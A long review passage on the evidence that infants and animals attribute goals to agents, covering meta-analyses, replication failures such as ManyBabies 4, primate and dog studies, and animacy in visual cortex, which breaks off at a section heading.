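Kunin and colleagues made the broadest check, using 28 published and 5 unpublished papers on what infants expect of agents and objects. They expressed each difference in looking time in standard deviations so that they could compare experiments with different films. The average violation effect, which is how much longer infants looked at the unexpected event than at the expected one, was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.37). This was about 25% more looking time, and 62 of the 76 studies found a difference in that direction. The average novelty effect was 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37).

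These effects are small, but chance would almost never produce them across so many infants. Violation effects were slightly larger in studies of agents than in studies of objects, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). On average, then, the findings about agents are about as strong as those about objects, such as the finding that infants expect an unsupported object to fall.

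Kunin and colleagues found that the novelty effect and the violation effect vary with different factors. The novelty effect was larger in studies that repeated the first event until infants lost interest than in studies with a fixed number of trials, and it was larger in infants who lost interest quickly. Neither factor made a detectable difference to the violation effect. Younger infants showed a larger violation effect than older ones, but not a larger novelty effect. Some critics suspect that the violation effect is only a second novelty effect, since the unexpected event has to look different from the expected one. These results are evidence against that, because whatever strengthens one effect should then also strengthen the other.

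This is good evidence that infants respond to something besides visual novelty, but it doesn't show what that is. In *The violation of expectation paradigm*, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) defend the method against several simpler explanations, such as a preference for familiar things. They accept, however, that longer looking in an experiment is evidence of an expectation only if researchers have carefully considered such explanations for that experiment.

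Kunin and colleagues warn against treating the result for age as support for an inborn concept, since researchers may give younger infants easier tasks. Easier tasks could hide the increase with age that we would expect if infants had to learn about agents slowly.

### Missing studies and small samples

The pooled figure is too high if disappointing experiments are missing from it. Kunin and colleagues tested for this in two ways and got conflicting answers. Results from imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the true value, but in the first test, imprecise studies with low violation effects seemed to be missing. There was no such gap for the novelty effect, which makes sense because nobody's chances of publication depended on it. In the second test, they looked for a surplus of statistically significant results and found none.

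Correcting for missing studies reduced the violation effect to 0.17 by one method and 0.23 by another, both still reliably above zero. Neither correction can fully make up for the many papers that Kunin and colleagues had to leave out because they lacked the necessary figures, including some in which infants looked longer at the expected event. The analysis was also not entirely independent, because one of its authors, Shari Liu, was first author of eight of the 33 papers.

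Even the uncorrected figure is bad news for anyone planning to test 25 infants. If every infant sees both events, an experiment has an 80% chance of a significant result when

number of infants ≈ (2.8 ÷ effect size)²

The effect size here is in standard deviations of the infants' difference scores. An infant's difference score is the time it looked at one event minus the time it looked at the other. Showing that the main group differs from a control group with no effect takes twice as many infants per group as showing an effect in the main group alone, because both groups' averages are noisy.

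| Violation effect | Infants needed for one group | Infants needed in each of two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (uncorrected) | 93 | 186 |
| 0.23 (one correction) | 151 | 302 |
| 0.17 (the other correction) | 285 | 569 |

An experiment with 25 infants would detect an effect size of 0.29 only about 30% of the time. A single result from so few infants, whether a success or a failure to replicate, is therefore weak evidence. Some experiments probably have much larger effects than the average and need fewer infants, but small samples can't reliably show which ones.

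### Efficient action

The average over all these studies could hide a failure of the result that matters most here, that infants expect agents to act efficiently. In *Teleological Stance*, Wik (2021) pooled only the tests of this expectation. The work is a student thesis at UiT The Arctic University of Norway. Mikołaj Hernik, who has published on goal attribution, supervised the thesis and checked its data for errors.

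Wik found 15 papers with 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. In the 36 experimental conditions, infants looked longer at the inefficient action by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. In the 17 control conditions, where the agent had already behaved inefficiently, the average was −0.07, which is not reliably different from zero.

The contrast is impressive, but selective publication could exaggerate it. An experiment is harder to publish if it finds no effect in the main condition or finds one in the control. Wik found signs of publication bias. Several of the experiments are also in Kunin and colleagues' data, so the two analyses don't independently confirm each other.

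The finding is most secure at about twelve months. Wik's review describes successful versions at that age that replaced the disc with puppets, real people or hands. Results for younger infants are less consistent. Six-month-olds did not pass the test with the animated disc in 1999. Nine-month-olds failed the versions with a hidden goal and a hidden obstacle, which twelve-month-olds passed. In a 2009 experiment by Amanda Brandone and Henry Wellman, infants of 10 and 12 months expected an efficient reach even from a person who had never managed to grasp the ball, but eight-month-olds expected it only if the person had succeeded.

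Some of these failures may be due to small samples, or to films that young infants find hard to follow. Three-month-olds have since passed a test with clearer films, but most of the data that Liu and Almeida pooled for that age come from one research group.

### The goal or the path

In Woodward's experiment with the hand and two toys, the hand that switches toys also follows its old path. Infants who look longer at it may be surprised by the change of goal, or may just like watching a familiar movement. The efficiency experiments mostly avoid this problem.

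*The pupil collaboration* (Sirois, Brisson and colleagues, 2023) used data from a replication with 30 nine-month-olds that could separate the two explanations. Each infant saw the hand reach for the old and new toys, in the old and new places. Looking times depended mainly on whether the hand followed its familiar path, whichever toy it reached for. An infant who prefers the familiar path would produce Woodward's original result without any idea of a goal.

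The experimenters had also measured the infants' pupils, which widen when something catches an infant's attention. Pupils react much faster than looking time can change, so some researchers had hoped they would be a better measure of surprise. Seven teams analysed the same recordings, each with its own method. Two found nothing significant, and the other five disagreed about which features of the events mattered. These results suggest that the choice of analysis can determine what researchers find.

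A preference for familiar paths is a serious rival explanation for Woodward's experiment, but it doesn't explain why her infants showed no such preference when a rod did the reaching, or why infants who watched a box with a handle showed none either. It is a poor explanation for the results on efficiency. In the control conditions of those experiments, infants had seen the same jump many times and still didn't look longer at it. If infants simply liked familiar events, the violation effect should also be larger when the unexpected event is the more familiar one, but Kunin and colleagues found no such difference across their data (p = 0.51).

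Studies of anticipatory looking support goal attribution less consistently. Daum and colleagues' nine-month-olds looked ahead to where the fish had gone before, not to the toy it had visited. In the same year, Erin Cannon and Woodward reported the opposite for 11-month-olds who watched a hand. After the toys changed places, the hand began to reach and stopped partway, and the infants looked towards the toy it had grasped before. They did not do this for a mechanical claw.

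Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to find out why the two experiments gave different results. Over five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds, they changed the fish film step by step into the hand film. First they showed the fish in Cannon and Woodward's trial order. Then they removed the screen that hid part of its path, replaced the fish with a hand and adjusted the timing. For the last experiment they filmed new videos as close as possible to the originals, which were no longer available. In every experiment the infants looked ahead to where the previous path led, not to the goal, whether the agent was a fish or a hand.

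A second laboratory showed a reaching hand and an animated walking figure to 104 people (11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults). The infants again anticipated the path. Two of the researchers, Manja Attig and Moritz Daum, had worked on the fish experiment, so they were not neutral, but they had designed the project to find the conditions under which infants would succeed.

This failure matters because attributing a goal is supposed to help an infant predict what an agent will do next. Perhaps infants can recognise a change of goal after seeing it, but can't work out the hand's new path in the second or so before it arrives. But the evidence that infants use goals to predict actions as they happen is weak.

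Toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did better in pilot studies for the second project of ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiments together. They looked ahead to an agent's goal. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which used anticipatory looking. The main study, with 521 toddlers and 703 adults, tested whether they also took account of what the agent knew. The adults' gaze differed depending on whether the agent knew something relevant, but the toddlers' gaze did not.

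This order fits Csibra and Gergely's theory that children understand goals before they understand what other people know. Schuwerk and colleagues are more cautious, because the toddlers may have understood the difference without showing it in their gaze. Baillargeon, who thinks infants attribute mental states, was one of the project's authors.

### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known failure to replicate concerns whether infants judge agents as good or bad. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. When the infants were offered both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. In 2011 Hamlin and Wynn reported similar results with other stories, including one in which a puppet struggled to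 open a box.

Other psychologists soon proposed a simpler explanation. In the original version, the climber bounced happily when it reached the top, so infants may have liked the helper because they associated it with the bouncing. In 2012 Damian Scarf and his colleagues made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, and infants preferred the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber in their version did not keep its eyes on the top of the hill, so infants couldn't tell where it wanted to go. In her 2015 experiment, infants preferred the helper only when the climber looked uphill.

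Direct replications have had mixed results. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to replicate the 2011 result with nine-month-olds. Csibra, a leading defender of infant goal attribution, was a co-author. In the two attempts, 62.5% and 50% of infants chose the helper, according to FORRT's replication database entry *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*. The entry also records a 2018 attempt that failed in the preregistered sample but succeeded when the analysis included every infant who had seen the story of the box. In 2026 another team found no reliable preference in 24 Norwegian infants (58% chose the helper) or 30 Javanese infants (57%).

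Hamlin gave one team detailed advice on its procedure, but only 16 of the team's 32 infants, aged 14 to 16 months, chose the helper.

None of these attempts was large enough to be decisive. If two in three infants really prefer the helper, a sample of 24 would give a significant result only about a quarter of the time, because at least 18 infants would have to choose the helper.

In a 2018 meta-analysis of published and unpublished experiments, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian found that roughly two in three infants chose the prosocial character over the antisocial one. They also found signs of publication bias and warned that the published results were probably inflated. *Prosocial evaluation*, a later meta-analysis that grew out of theirs, counts both choices and looking times as possible evidence. Looking times could matter because an infant could notice that one character helps without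 wanting to take hold of it.

ManyBabies made the hill experiment its fourth project and published the results in 2025. It tested infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents and got usable data from 567 of them. Among infants who saw a character trying to climb the hill, 49.34% chose the helper. Other infants saw the same pushing done to an inanimate object, and 55.85% of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure was reliably different from 50%. If about half the infants saw the climber, the margin of error on the first figure is about 6 percentage points, which rules out a preference for the helper near two in three.

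*Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025), later published by the same team, revises the analysis of whether infants who had lost interest in the films before choosing made different choices from the others. The corrected analysis found no difference, but the Bayes factor of 1.73 in favour of no effect is too weak to rule one out. The correction did not change the study's conclusions.

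Hamlin helped write the ManyBabies 4 article, which concludes that infants' preference for helpers is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or later to develop. In PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates*, the psychologist Madeline Reinecke answers "perhaps" and points out that several earlier replications had succeeded. Infants may also prefer helpers in other stories, since ManyBabies 4 tested only the hill scenario. But the hill experiment was the original evidence, and the preference it reported was far too strong to be consistent with the new result.

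### Why goal attribution survives

To choose the helper, an infant must see that the climber is trying to reach the top, and that one character helps it do so while the other prevents it. The infant must then like the helper better and reach for it. If infants failed at any of these steps, about half would choose the helper.

Suppose 80% of infants understand the climber's goal, 70% of those see who helped, 60% of those like the helper better, and 60% of those act on it, while all the other infants choose at random. Then 20% of infants choose the helper because they like it better, and half of the remaining 80% choose it by chance, for a total of 60%. If only 5% of the infants who see who helped like the helper better, the total falls to 51%, although just as many infants understand the goal.

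Some evidence suggests that infants notice more than their choices reveal. In a 2025 experiment with the story of the box, their brain activity differed between scenes of helping and hindering, in a component that researchers link to social processing. The activity did not indicate that they wanted to approach the helper or avoid the hinderer. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) raises the possibility that infants in some earlier experiments preferred whichever character interacted more with the one in need. If so, they would have had no reason to consider the goal of the character in need.

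ManyBabies 4 therefore removes a piece of indirect evidence that infants understand goals, but it doesn't show that they fail to understand them. If infants had reliably preferred helpers over hinderers, but not with an inanimate object, that preference would have been hard to explain unless they knew what the climber wanted.

The result is also a reason for caution about the pooled figures. The meta-analysis of helper studies estimated that two in three infants choose the helper. If infants' preferences follow a bell curve, this puts the average preference 0.43 standard deviations above neutral, the same as Wik's estimate for efficient action. Both estimates drew on many laboratories, but a large experiment did not reproduce the one for helpers.

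The result on efficient action could also fail to replicate, but this seems less likely because it has mostly recurred at twelve months when researchers changed the agent or the scene. Direct replications of the helper result, by contrast, had been failing for years before ManyBabies 4. A preregistered experiment with several hundred infants, including a control group, would be a much better test than another meta-analysis.

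### How secure each finding is

| Finding | How secure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infants look longer at unexpected events involving agents | Secure, but the effect is small | It remains after correction for missing studies |
| One-year-olds expect efficient action | Fairly secure | It recurs with different agents, and control groups show no effect |
| Three-month-olds expect efficient action | Promising | One preregistered replication succeeded, but most of the data come from one group |
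| Infants expect a hand to keep reaching for the same toy | Moderately secure | Many variations have worked, but a preference for familiar paths may explain some of them |
| Toddlers look ahead to an agent's goal | Moderately secure | The ManyBabies 2 pilots found it, but smaller studies disagree |
| One-year-olds look ahead to an agent's goal | Doubtful | Two laboratories found that infants anticipate the path |
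| Toddlers' gaze reflects what an agent knows | Unsupported | A study of 521 toddlers found no difference |
| Infants prefer the helper in the hill story | Probably false, or very weak | A study in 37 laboratories found no preference |

The most reliable evidence that infants attribute goals comes from one-year-olds, who have had a year to learn from other people. Results from much younger babies would be the strongest support for an inborn concept, but they are less reliable.

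## Which animals attribute goals, and to what

Like newly hatched chicks, zebrafish and dogs respond to animacy cues. *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs* (Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai, 2026) cites preference tests in which both species distinguished animate-looking movement from more ambiguous movement. In one of the cited experiments, dogs looked at and touched an unfamiliar robot more often if they had seen it start from rest and change speed. These results show what attracts animals, but only tests of what they expect can reveal whether they attribute goals.

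An animal might attribute goals only to familiar kinds of agent, such as members of its own species or the people who feed it. Infants who expect a plain box to keep going to the same object have the more general ability that an abstract concept of agent should provide. So we need to know both whether an animal attributes goals and what it attributes them to.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

In 2004 the psychologist Claudia Uller gave infant chimpanzees the detour test that Gergely and colleagues had designed for human infants. Four chimpanzees, aged 5 to 11 months, watched a block jump over a wall to reach a ball. Torabian and Grossman report that after the wall was removed, the chimpanzees looked longer when the block made the same jump than when it went straight to the ball. Uller concluded that they did as well as human infants.

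The experiment tested only four chimpanzees, and all four would look longer at the jump one time in 16 even if chimpanzees didn't care which path the block took. These chimpanzees had also lived in a nursery since birth and had plenty of contact with people. Uller had already retracted an earlier version of the experiment with adults, which *Goal attribution in chimpanzees* (Uller and Nichols, 2000) had reported as a success. The trials in that version varied in length when they should all have lasted ten seconds.

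The evidence that apes understand people's goals is much broader. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Call and Tomasello (2008) found "solid evidence" from several kinds of experiment that chimpanzees understand others' goals and intentions. They found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs, but Torabian and Grossman describe a later eye-tracking study in which apes seemed to anticipate what a person with a false belief would do.

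Fumihiro Kano and Josep Call tracked the eye movements of 19 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans (Association for Psychological Science, *Great Apes Share Our Ability to Predict Goal-Oriented Actions*). The apes watched films of a hand or a mechanical claw repeatedly taking one of two objects, which then changed places. According to Lonardo, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Do dogs preferentially encode the identity of the target object*, the apes expected the hand to go to the same object and the claw to go to the same place. Cannon and Woodward found this pattern in 11-month-old infants, but Ganglmayer and colleagues could not reproduce it, so the ape result also needs replication before anyone concludes that apes are better at this than human infants.

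Krupenye and Hare (2018), in *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help*, also showed 24 bonobos an animated version of the story of the climber on the hill, in which all the shapes had eyes. The bonobos then chose between paper cut-outs of the helper and the hinderer, each lying on a piece of apple, and they chose the hinderer 62.5% of the time. When the shape being pushed had no eyes and never moved by itself, they showed no reliable preference, so they were not simply choosing whichever shape pushed downwards.

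Krupenye and Hare think that bonobos are attracted to dominant individuals. In another of their experiments, bonobos watched one shape repeatedly drive another away from the middle of the screen, and they chose the dominant shape 60.4% of the time. The bonobos that preferred the hinderer may have understood that the climber wanted to reach the top and that the hinderer prevented it. But they could have preferred the hinderer just because it overpowered another living thing. That would require them to see the shapes as alive, but not to attribute a goal to the climber.

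The preference appeared only in bonobos aged nine or older, both with the hill films and in a similar experiment with human actors. Krupenye and Hare contrasted it with human infants' preference for helpers. The 37 laboratories of ManyBabies 4 have since failed to find that preference in infants. The bonobos' preference may be real, but it is no longer clear that human infants differ from bonobos in this way.

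### Monkeys

Monkeys seem to understand the goals of animals and people better than those of objects. In two studies described by Schafroth and colleagues, marmosets (small South American monkeys) looked longer when another marmoset, or a robot that resembled one, acted against its earlier goal, but not when a black box did. *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?* (Marshall-Pescini, Ceretta and Prato-Previde, 2014) adds that marmosets also attributed goals to humans and responded less clearly to the robot than to real marmosets.

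The "narrow scope" view predicted this for human infants, who it said would start with familiar bodies and generalise later. Marmosets may know how marmosets and people behave without having a general concept of agent. But human infants also fail to attribute goals to a box if it gives too little sign of controlling its own movements, so marmosets might succeed with a box that behaved more like an agent.

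Macaques have passed some tests with human actors. Torabian and Grossman describe an experiment in which a person touched one of two containers with his elbow. Rhesus macaques favoured that container when his hands were full, but not when they were free. This suggests that the monkeys considered whether the action made sense in the circumstances. Chimpanzees and tamarins, a kind of South American monkey, gave similar results. Schafroth and colleagues note that other research conflicts with the claim that monkeys distinguish deliberate from accidental cues to where food is. Experience may also matter. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues cite a study in which macaques treated familiar human actions, but not unfamiliar ones, as goal-directed.

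Atsumi, Koda and Masataka (2017), in *Goal attribution to inanimate moving objects by Japanese macaques (Macaca fuscata)*, studied whether macaques see goals in moving shapes. Using pieces of sweet potato as rewards, they trained two monkeys to touch a screen when one shape chased another and to do nothing when the shapes moved at random. The monkeys needed 23 and 30 sessions of 100 trials to get 80% right, and a third monkey, who joined later, needed 61.

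The monkeys then saw new films without rewards. They picked out the chases but responded only at chance when the two shapes moved in perfect synchrony, so they had not just learned to look for similar paths. In another test, the shapes stayed as close together as in a chase but moved haphazardly. All three monkeys responded to these films less often than to chases but more often than to random movement, so they were relying partly on the distance between the shapes. People treated the haphazard films much like the random ones.

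Schafroth and colleagues object that the monkeys may have learned, over thousands of trials, which features of movement bring food. A monkey could learn to recognise when one shape keeps heading for another without expecting the chaser to do anything in particular next. Atsumi and colleagues acknowledge that training allows monkeys to use various strategies and that three animals are too few to draw conclusions about the species.

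Schafroth and colleagues avoided the problem by showing six untrained rhesus macaques the three kinds of triangle film (random, goal-directed and mental-state). The monkeys watched only 29.9% of the time, whereas monkeys in the same laboratory typically watch films of other monkeys, food or predators 60–80% of the time. They watched the goal-directed films the most (39.8%, against about 25% for each of the others), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the shapes' peak speed. How long the monkeys' gaze rested on each film was also unrelated to how intentional people had judged the movement to be.

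Hirel, Meunier and colleagues (2025), in *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, showed the bonobos' hill films to 12 macaques of another species. These monkeys also often looked away, watching about 40% of the time before their first choice. They chose the helper 26 times out of 48. They might have had no preference, or they might have watched too little to follow the story.

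Marmosets differ from macaques in how they watch the triangle films. Dureux, Zanini and colleagues (2023), in *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets*, tracked the eyes of 11 marmosets and 11 people. People's fixations were longer in the films about mental states, at 433 milliseconds, than in those about goals (about 280) or random movement (about 308). The marmosets' fixations lasted about 230 milliseconds in all three kinds of film. But both species spent more of their time looking near the larger triangle in the mental-state films than in the other two kinds.

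Dureux and colleagues also scanned the brains of six marmosets and found that the mental-state films produced more activity than the random ones across a wide network, much as they did in people. They conclude that marmosets distinguish between the two. Marmosets could do this without understanding states of mind, since the films also differ in how the triangles move.

The comparison between goal-directed and random films is more relevant to goal attribution. People looked at the larger triangle more in the goal-directed films, but marmosets looked at it equally in both. The scans did not include the goal-directed films. The study therefore adds no evidence that marmosets attribute simple goals to shapes, even though its marmoset results look more humanlike than those from macaques.

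### Dogs

Marshall-Pescini and colleagues adapted Woodward's experiment for pet dogs. A woman repeatedly walked up to one of two objects, a globe or a watering can, then crouched down and touched it. Other dogs saw a black box bump into the object. When the dogs had lost interest, the experimenters swapped the objects. The table gives the dogs' average looking times in seconds:

| What the dogs watched | Number of dogs | Same object, new place | New object, same place |
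|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 19 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| Box | 21 | 5.6 | 4.1 |

The dogs looked reliably longer when the person changed objects. With the box, the difference went the other way but could have been due to chance. The result for the person depends on averaging three trials of each kind. On the first trial alone, the dogs looked at the two events for about the same time (5.9 and 6.9 seconds), perhaps because both were new.

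Besides being lifeless, the box differed from the person because an experimenter behind a curtain moved it with a long stick. Infants stop attributing a goal to a box when it has a handle that leads out of sight, so dogs that noticed the stick may have had a similar reason not to treat the box as an agent.

Lonardo and colleagues got different results when they tracked dogs' eyes. In their first experiment, 13 dogs watched Kano and Call's films of a hand and a claw, and their first looks favoured neither the old object nor the old place. The films ran quickly and showed the hand from above, an unusual view for a dog. The second experiment used slower films in which a person approached a toy and kicked it, or a large box approached and bumped it. In the films of the person, only 11 of the 19 dogs looked at either toy in anticipation. Three looked first at the toy she had kicked before, and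 eight at the toy now in its place.

The dogs' pupils widened more when the agent took a new path to the old toy than when it took the old path to a new toy, whether the agent was the person or the box. If wider pupils are a sign of surprise, the dogs expected the agent to go to the same place as before. But Lonardo and colleagues calculate that their sample was probably too small to detect even a large effect on first looks, so the experiment is only weak evidence that dogs do not anticipate goals.

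*Dogs Rely On Visual Cues Rather Than On Effector-Specific Movement Representations* found only one sign that dogs predicted another dog's target. It came from a single trial, and only when the researchers counted looks at the target by dogs that had not first looked at the agent. This gives little support to the idea that dogs do better with other dogs, as marmosets do with marmosets.

Gedai and colleagues tested whether animacy cues lead dogs to attribute goals. Each dog first got to know one of four actors, either a person who walked around the room or one of three robots. One robot interacted with a person, and another started from rest and suddenly changed speed. The third, "ambiguous" robot was already moving at a steady speed whenever it came into view, and the dogs could not see it stop or turn.

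The actor then approached the same one of two objects ten times before the experimenters swapped the objects' positions. On the next trial, before the actor turned towards either object, dogs in all four groups looked longer at the one it had approached before. In later trials, when the actor went to the other object, dogs looked longer at the one it had usually approached. The groups did not differ reliably on either measure.

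If dogs attribute goals only to things that seem alive, they should have responded differently to the ambiguous robot. Gedai and colleagues suggest that the dogs treated it like the others because they saw it start and turn on its own during the ten approaches. All three robots had therefore moved like living things before the test, so the experiment had no clearly inanimate object for comparison. The dogs' success with every actor is equally consistent with animacy cues triggering goal attribution and with dogs forming the same expectation about anything that keeps going to the same object.

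The dogs might also have become interested in an object because something had approached it ten times, without expecting anything of the actor. That would explain why they looked at it before the actor turned, but it explains the later trials less well. If they had simply found that object more interesting, they should also have preferred it when the actor went to it, yet they looked about equally at both objects.

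Gedai and colleagues recommend also testing dogs with an object that something else visibly sets in motion. If dogs formed no expectation about such an object, animacy would matter after all. If they did, they would resemble the twelve-month-old infants who seem to attribute goals even to launched shapes. Adding an obstacle would also be useful, because none of these experiments tested whether dogs expect an actor to stop making a detour once it is unnecessary, which Csibra requires as evidence of goal attribution.

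### Teasing and clumsiness

Another test compares how an animal reacts to a person who won't hand over food and to one who can't. A teasing experimenter offers the food and pulls it back, while a clumsy one drops it or is blocked from handing it over. The animal gets no food in either case, so if it reacts differently, it may be responding to what the person is trying to do.

Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, tested 96 pet dogs in two experiments. The dogs were more impatient when an experimenter teased them than when one was clumsy, but they later showed no measurable preference between a person who had teased them and one who had been clumsy. Völter and colleagues list similar reactions in 12 chimpanzees, 6 capuchin monkeys, 21 horses, 15 Tonkean macaques and 3 African grey parrots.

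The parrot result is important because it comes from birds and tests whether they attribute goals, which the chicks' choices between moving shapes do not. But only three parrots were tested, and they saw only the teasing and blocked versions, so they may have noticed the barrier rather than the person's intention. Any animal that people feed by hand also has many chances to learn that a hand pulled back sharply means no food. The test also did not measure whether any of these animals would attribute a goal to a box.

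### Placing the results on the evolutionary tree

Torabian and Grossman give approximate dates for when other primates' ancestors separated from ours. The dogs' lineage separated earlier than that of any monkey.

| Animals | Separated from our lineage | Goals of people or their own species | Goals of unfamiliar objects or shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | About 7 million years ago | Good evidence | Some evidence, but from few animals |
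| Macaques | 20–30 million years ago | Moderate evidence | Possible evidence after long training |
| Marmosets | 30–40 million years ago | Moderate evidence | No evidence with a box; unclear with triangles |
| Dogs | Earlier than the monkeys | Conflicting evidence | Conflicting evidence |

The simplest explanation for the primate results is that these species inherited the ability from a shared ancestor. If humans, apes and both groups of monkeys attribute goals to familiar agents, their common ancestor probably did too, and Torabian and Grossman suggest that this understanding may be about 40 million years old. If so, these species together provide little more than one independent case for judging whether "agent" is a natural concept.

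Attributing goals to unfamiliar shapes may be a more recent ability, shared only by humans and other apes. If so, evolution first produced something narrower than the abstract concept Spelke describes and extended it later. However, the evidence that apes and monkeys differ depends heavily on four chimpanzees and on films that the monkeys hardly watched. Bottlenose dolphins did better in a study that Hirel and colleagues describe. They distinguished helpful from harmful shapes in films adapted to them, in which the shapes moved in ways more relevant to dolphins than climbing a hill. Monkeys might also do better with shapes that moved like a monkey competing for food.

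If dogs attribute goals, they could have inherited the ability from an ancestor they share with primates, or it could have evolved independently in the two lineages (convergence). Marshall-Pescini and colleagues mention the idea that dogs' social abilities became more humanlike during some 30,000 years of living with people. But this kind of convergence would be poor evidence that any good predictor develops the concept of an agent, because understanding humans was what helped dogs survive. Wolves would be a better test, particularly those that grew up with little human contact.

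Each dog may also have learned about goals from its own experience, since the dogs in Marshall-Pescini and colleagues' study were nearly six years old on average and lived in people's homes. Such learning would count against an inborn concept but not against a natural one. Dogs and humans would still not be fully independent examples, because they inherited much of the brain they learn with from a common ancestor.

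Responses to animacy cues extend much further across the evolutionary tree, to chicks and zebrafish. Either these responses are very old, or several lineages evolved them separately. Spelke's theory that animals share an ancient system for representing agents also predicts that young birds and fish expect agents to act efficiently.

The animals in the goal experiments also have similar ways of life. Most are social mammals whose mothers care for them, and most had lived with people or depended on them for food. Tests on tortoises, which hatch without a parent to follow, would be more informative. So would tests on jumping spiders, which hunt alone and whose ancestors separated from ours long before birds or mammals existed. If an inexperienced spider expected unfamiliar prey to take the shortest path around a new obstacle, that would be much better evidence for a natural concept than another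 positive result from apes or dogs.

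## The division between animate and inanimate in visual cortex and in neural networks

In humans, monkeys and dogs, part of the visual cortex responds differently to pictures of animals than to pictures of inanimate objects. Artificial neural networks trained on photographs make a similar division. If such different learners all separate animals from other things, the division may exist in the world rather than being a product of how they learn, as people who think "agent" is a natural concept would expect. But an animal is not the same thing as an agent, and a still picture shows only what something looks like.

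### Comparing patterns of activity

Signals from the eyes first reach early visual cortex at the back of the brain, where cells respond to simple features such as edges. The ventral visual pathway runs forward from there along the underside of the brain to ventral temporal cortex, which responds to whole objects. Researchers study this pathway with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen (a sign of neural activity) in small cubes of brain called voxels.

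Each picture a person sees produces a pattern of activity across hundreds of voxels. Representational similarity analysis compares these patterns. Suppose someone in a scanner looks at a parrot, a camel, a car and a mug. The researcher correlates the patterns for each of the six pairs, then compares the results with simple models of how the brain might sort the objects. A model gives a pair 1 if the two objects belong to the same class and 0 if they don't. The figures here are invented:

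| Pair | Similarity in cortex | Animacy model | Size model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot and camel | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Car and mug | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Parrot and mug | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Camel and car | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Parrot and car | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Camel and mug | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation with the cortex is 0.83 for the animacy model, the highest value that model could reach, and zero for the size model. This person's cortex therefore separates animals from objects but not large things from small ones.

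The same calculation works for a neural network, with artificial units in place of voxels. Researchers don't need to know which unit corresponds to which voxel, because they compare only the two lists of similarities. They can compare a baby with an adult, or a person with a monkey, in the same way.

In 2008 the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and his colleagues reported that animate and inanimate objects form separate clusters in human ventral temporal cortex, and that monkeys have a similar division. *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog* extends the comparison to dogs, whose brains responded more consistently to pictures of faces and bodies than to pictures of inanimate objects. All three species could have inherited the division from a common ancestor, so they may count as only one independent case of it.

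Ten years before Kriegeskorte's study, Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton proposed that evolution built the distinction into the brain, since an animal that quickly detects other animals has an advantage. In *Visual object categorization in infancy*, Spriet, Abassi and colleagues (2022) also favour an evolutionary explanation, noting that the division is much the same in monkeys and in people with different visual experience. But similar brains could also learn similar divisions, because nearly everyone grows up seeing both animals and objects.

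### What the division tracks

The division is a matter of degree. Ventral temporal cortex responds to people and other mammals in the most "animate" way, and much less so to insects and reptiles. In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) tested two explanations. Some animals may look more like typical animals, or people may see some animals as having more of a mind, which Thorat and colleagues call agency.

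Looking like a typical animal and seeming to have thoughts and feelings usually go together, as they do in a cat. But a dolphin and a trout look about equally animal-like, and people credit the dolphin with much more of a mind. Thorat and colleagues asked 16 people to rate how much each of 40 animals can think and feel. They used a neural network and a visual search task to measure how animal-like each one looks. In the search task, people take longer to spot a picture among others that resemble it. The researchers then chose 12 animals for which the ratings of mind were almost unrelated to the network's measure of looks.

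Seventeen people in a scanner viewed pictures of these animals and of humans, cars, chairs and plants. The researchers used other pictures to train a classifier to tell animate from inanimate things by their activity patterns in ventral temporal cortex, then scored each object by how far its pattern fell on the animate side. The scores correlated with agency at 0.30 and with visual appearance at 0.23. Controlling for the other factor reduced the correlations to 0.23 for agency and 0.12 for appearance. Together, the two factors reached 0.37, close to the maximum of 0.39 that noise in the data allowed. Appearance mattered more towards the back of the region and agency further forward.

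This is good evidence that the division reflects more than looks, at least in adults. But being an agent, in the sense used here, doesn't depend on thinking and feeling. A snake hunting a mouse acts towards a goal and adjusts to what the mouse does, just as a cat would, yet the classifier on average put reptiles on the inanimate side. Thorat and colleagues seem to have measured something closer to how humanlike an animal's mind appears.

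Simple visual features, such as curved outlines and fur, could by themselves separate most animals from most objects. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, controlled for these features with "visual anagrams", computer-generated pictures that people can see as two different things although nearly all the simple features stay the same. They found that the visual system still distinguishes animate from inanimate. The visual system must therefore respond to how the features combine into an animal, which is still a matter of appearance.

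### A mug shaped like a cow

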